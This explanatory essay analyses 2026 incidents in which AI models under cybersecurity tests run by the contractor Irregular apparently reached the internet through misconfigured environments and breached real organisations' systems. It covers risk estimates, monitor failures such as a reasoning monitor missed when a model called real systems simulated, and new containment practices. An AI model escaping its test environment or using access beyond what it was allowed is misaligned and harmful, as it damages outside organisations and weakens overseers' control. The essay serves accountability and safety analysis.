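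Several laboratories buy these tests from a contractor called Irregular. The company's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes running thousands of simulations before a model's release, usually within 48 to 72 hours. In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that models had reached the internet from tests run by Irregular and broken into real organisations' systems while working on the assigned exercise.

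### Three laboratories and one contractor

The fullest account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which attributes the incidents to a "misunderstanding" with the company Irregular. Anthropic's instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but neither company knew that the test machines were connected. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. It told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

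The search missed a fourth incident, from January, because the AI agent Anthropic used to go through the records overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while preparing files for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had its model Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The review found no further cases of similar severity, although a reviewer from the same model family may overlook some of the same problems.

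Google's three incidents happened in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular notified the laboratories in late July and that Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had revealed them. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google saw no need to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended. Google apparently meant that the model had stopped by itself. The test network's isolation should have been the first safeguard, but it had failed without anyone noticing.

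Meta, which has disclosed the least, attributed its case to a configuration error by Irregular and promised a full retrospective, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing*. The article says Irregular alerted Meta after identifying the breach. Financial Express' *How Meta’s AI breached a real-world corporate network* reports that the alert came immediately after the incident. Neither article gives the date of the test, so the delay before the alert could have been days or months.

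| Laboratory | Who configured the test | Who was meant to check it | Time unnoticed | Who found the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Irregular built the environment; Anthropic wrote the instruction about internet access | Not stated | About seven months for the January incident, three for the one in April | Anthropic |
| Google | Irregular | Not stated | About two to three months | Irregular told Google |
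| Meta | Irregular, according to Meta | Not stated | Unknown | Irregular told Meta |

These discoveries probably all resulted from OpenAI's disclosure, which prompted Anthropic's search. Anthropic told Irregular, which says it informed the other laboratories in late July. None of the companies has described a routine check that found the open connection.

### Gaps in the accounts

No company has named the person or team responsible for checking the connection. Anthropic concedes that both sides could have tested the internet paths beforehand, watched the runs live and reviewed the logs more thoroughly. US congressman Greg Casar (2026) asked whether anyone had seen unexpected traffic before 23 July and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. He complained in September that Anthropic had not answered.

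An unnamed source told Sabin that the laboratories and Irregular were not fully aligned on procedures and safeguards, so it was unclear how each side expected the tests, which typically had internet access, to run. If so, each side may have done what it intended, with an engineer at Irregular deliberately leaving the connection on for realism while Anthropic's staff wrote instructions for a sealed network. The open connection would then not have been a slip. Irregular says the access was unintentional, but also that controlled access is sometimes critical for a realistic test.

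The two companies also describe the extent of the error differently. Irregular traces the issue to a single scenario, in which its engineers chose a company name that belonged to a real website. They normally check for such overlaps but missed this little-known site. Anthropic says its first three incidents each involved a different scenario, and it reports a shared name in only one. If Anthropic is right, the connection was open in several scenarios, and correcting the name would have fixed only one. Outsiders cannot determine which account is correct without the logs.

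### Equipment that can use an opening

A wrong setting on passive equipment often does no harm until something else happens. If an operator leaves the drain valve of an empty tank open, nothing spills until someone fills the tank, and a colleague may close it before then. A rare second event therefore keeps the estimated risk low in an event tree.

A system that works towards a goal can itself cause the second event by trying other routes, including an open connection, when the intended one is blocked. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that security tests are especially likely to produce this behaviour because they favour persistence and working around obstacles, and because testers run them many thousands of times.

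Irregular puts the incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, which sounds negligible. But if the chance were 1 in 10,000 per run with an open connection, the chance of at least one incident in a test of 5,000 runs would be

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^5,000 ≈ 0.39.

If one in 200 tests of the model had an open connection that nobody caught, about one test in 500 would harm an outsider. A conventional program that contacts only the addresses on a list would do harm only if the list also contained a wrong address. If that happened in one test in 500, one test in 100,000 would do harm. An analyst who applied this estimate to the model would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 200.

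The 1 in 200 and the wrong-address rate are invented, and the published figures do not give the chance of harm once a connection is open. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, but the company has not said how many of the 141,006 runs had an open connection. If only 1,000 did, the rate would be about 1 in 170. The runs were also not independent, since four of the six harmful ones belonged to the same exercise and reached the same organisation. If harmful runs cluster like this, fewer tests will cause harm than the formula predicts, but those that do may cause it repeatedly.

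Much of the difference in this example comes from repetition, which would also raise the risk from a conventional program that failed at random. Goal-directed behaviour also links errors that an analyst might otherwise treat as unrelated. If an engineer accidentally makes the intended target unreachable, the AI model is more likely to look for another route and use a connection that another error left open. In the Swiss cheese model, holes in the defences line up by chance, but a system that searches can try many paths until it finds one through. The risk per run may also change with each new AI model, so past results are a poor guide.

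Anthropic has some evidence that models make use of configuration errors more often than a count of harmful cases would suggest. It reviewed its recent internal tests and found various errors that models had used, none of which led to a breach of outside systems.

Security engineers have long assumed that attackers will look for open connections, but they usually picture an attacker outside the network. In these tests, the attacker was the system being tested.

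### Whether ordinary checks would have been enough

The incidents look largely like ordinary configuration errors. Before the test, an engineer could have tried to open an outside website from the test machine, and a second person could have signed off the result, much as engineering standards require independent checks of critical items. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and Irregular thinks better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents of this kind.

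The objection is right about the remedy for these errors, but a sign-off works only if people agree on the correct setting. A checker whose specification allowed internet access would have approved the open connection, just as testers who share the developers' labels approve the developers' errors. Catching the error required comparing the machine's setup with what Anthropic had told the model. An early sign-off can also go out of date, because anyone can register a website under the fictional company's name after the check, so Irregular wants to review its scenarios again before each run.

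Organisations also decide how much to check based on the harm they expect. Anthropic acknowledges that a test network containing only fictional scenarios may appear low-risk. Managers who believe that a wrong setting will rarely matter have little reason to delay a 48-hour test for a second signature. The higher estimate of harm would justify the delay, so the argument about goal-directed systems matters even if requiring a second signature is an old practice.

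A configuration check could have found every setting correct and still missed the flaw through which OpenAI's models escaped, because nobody knew about it. Irregular expects that existing safeguards may no longer be enough as models become stronger. Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, but its September assessment revised this view and also found serious faults in the models' behaviour.

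### What the companies changed

Anthropic stopped all its security tests on 23 July. By 31 August, it had resumed both its internal tests and those by outside partners, according to Anthropic. It had also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for manual review or a better monitor. The company admitted that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. It now applies the following practices and has asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to them:

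- Verify the isolation before every test. By default, the environment connects only to the model.
- Let the model look for a way out first, under close human supervision and without internet access.
- Confirm that the exercise can be solved.
- State in the instructions which systems and actions are allowed.
- Monitor every run live, and stop it and alert a person if the model goes beyond what is allowed.

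Anthropic also wants testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", which becomes false if someone misconfigures the network. The instruction still applies after such a mistake, so this change is an easy and sensible protection against human error.

Live monitoring is a bigger change, because Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of records afterwards. It is also difficult, because the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks that belong to the exercise, and Irregular reports that most existing tools flag these too. With one real incident in 10,000 runs, a monitor that wrongly flagged 1 percent of runs would produce about 100 false alarms for each real incident. People may then stop taking the alarms seriously. In a related task, Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training environments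 as false positives.

A monitor can also depend too much on the model it checks. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the first three incidents, the new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. Another type, which reads the model's written reasoning after the run, missed one incident because the reasoning described the real systems as simulated. A monitor that used only network records would not have had this weakness.

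In April, before anyone had found the configuration errors, Anthropic began an effort that moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their earlier work. Anthropic admits that the effort overlooked tests, especially those run by third parties.

The division of duties with contractors remains rather weak. Anthropic's practices leave most of the checks to the organisation that runs the test, which may also have built the environment. They do not require a named person at Anthropic to confirm that the environment is isolated before the contractor gets access to the model. A short connection test by an Anthropic engineer would add a separate check with little effort. Irregular plans to document each set-up and its assumptions with its customers. It is also expanding manual review and creating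 an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. Google told Sabin that it had worked with its testing partner on changes to the partner's processes, but gave no details.

### Outside verification

By early November 2026, nobody outside the companies appears to have publicly verified that the new measures work. In September, Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents over eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR would have access to staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reported in October that METR researchers were also getting employee-level access to internal systems for safety reviews.

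METR's other work on Anthropic that autumn does not fill the gap. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on a report that Anthropic had written. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's report of 5 November covered the use of AI in Anthropic's own research and was separate from the investigation of the incidents.

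Anthropic has released the record of the run that worries it most, which lets outsiders examine the model's conduct but not the new checks. An evaluator could test those checks by deliberately leaving open a connection that leads only to a harmless dummy network, then seeing whether the laboratory or the contractor notices before the security test begins.
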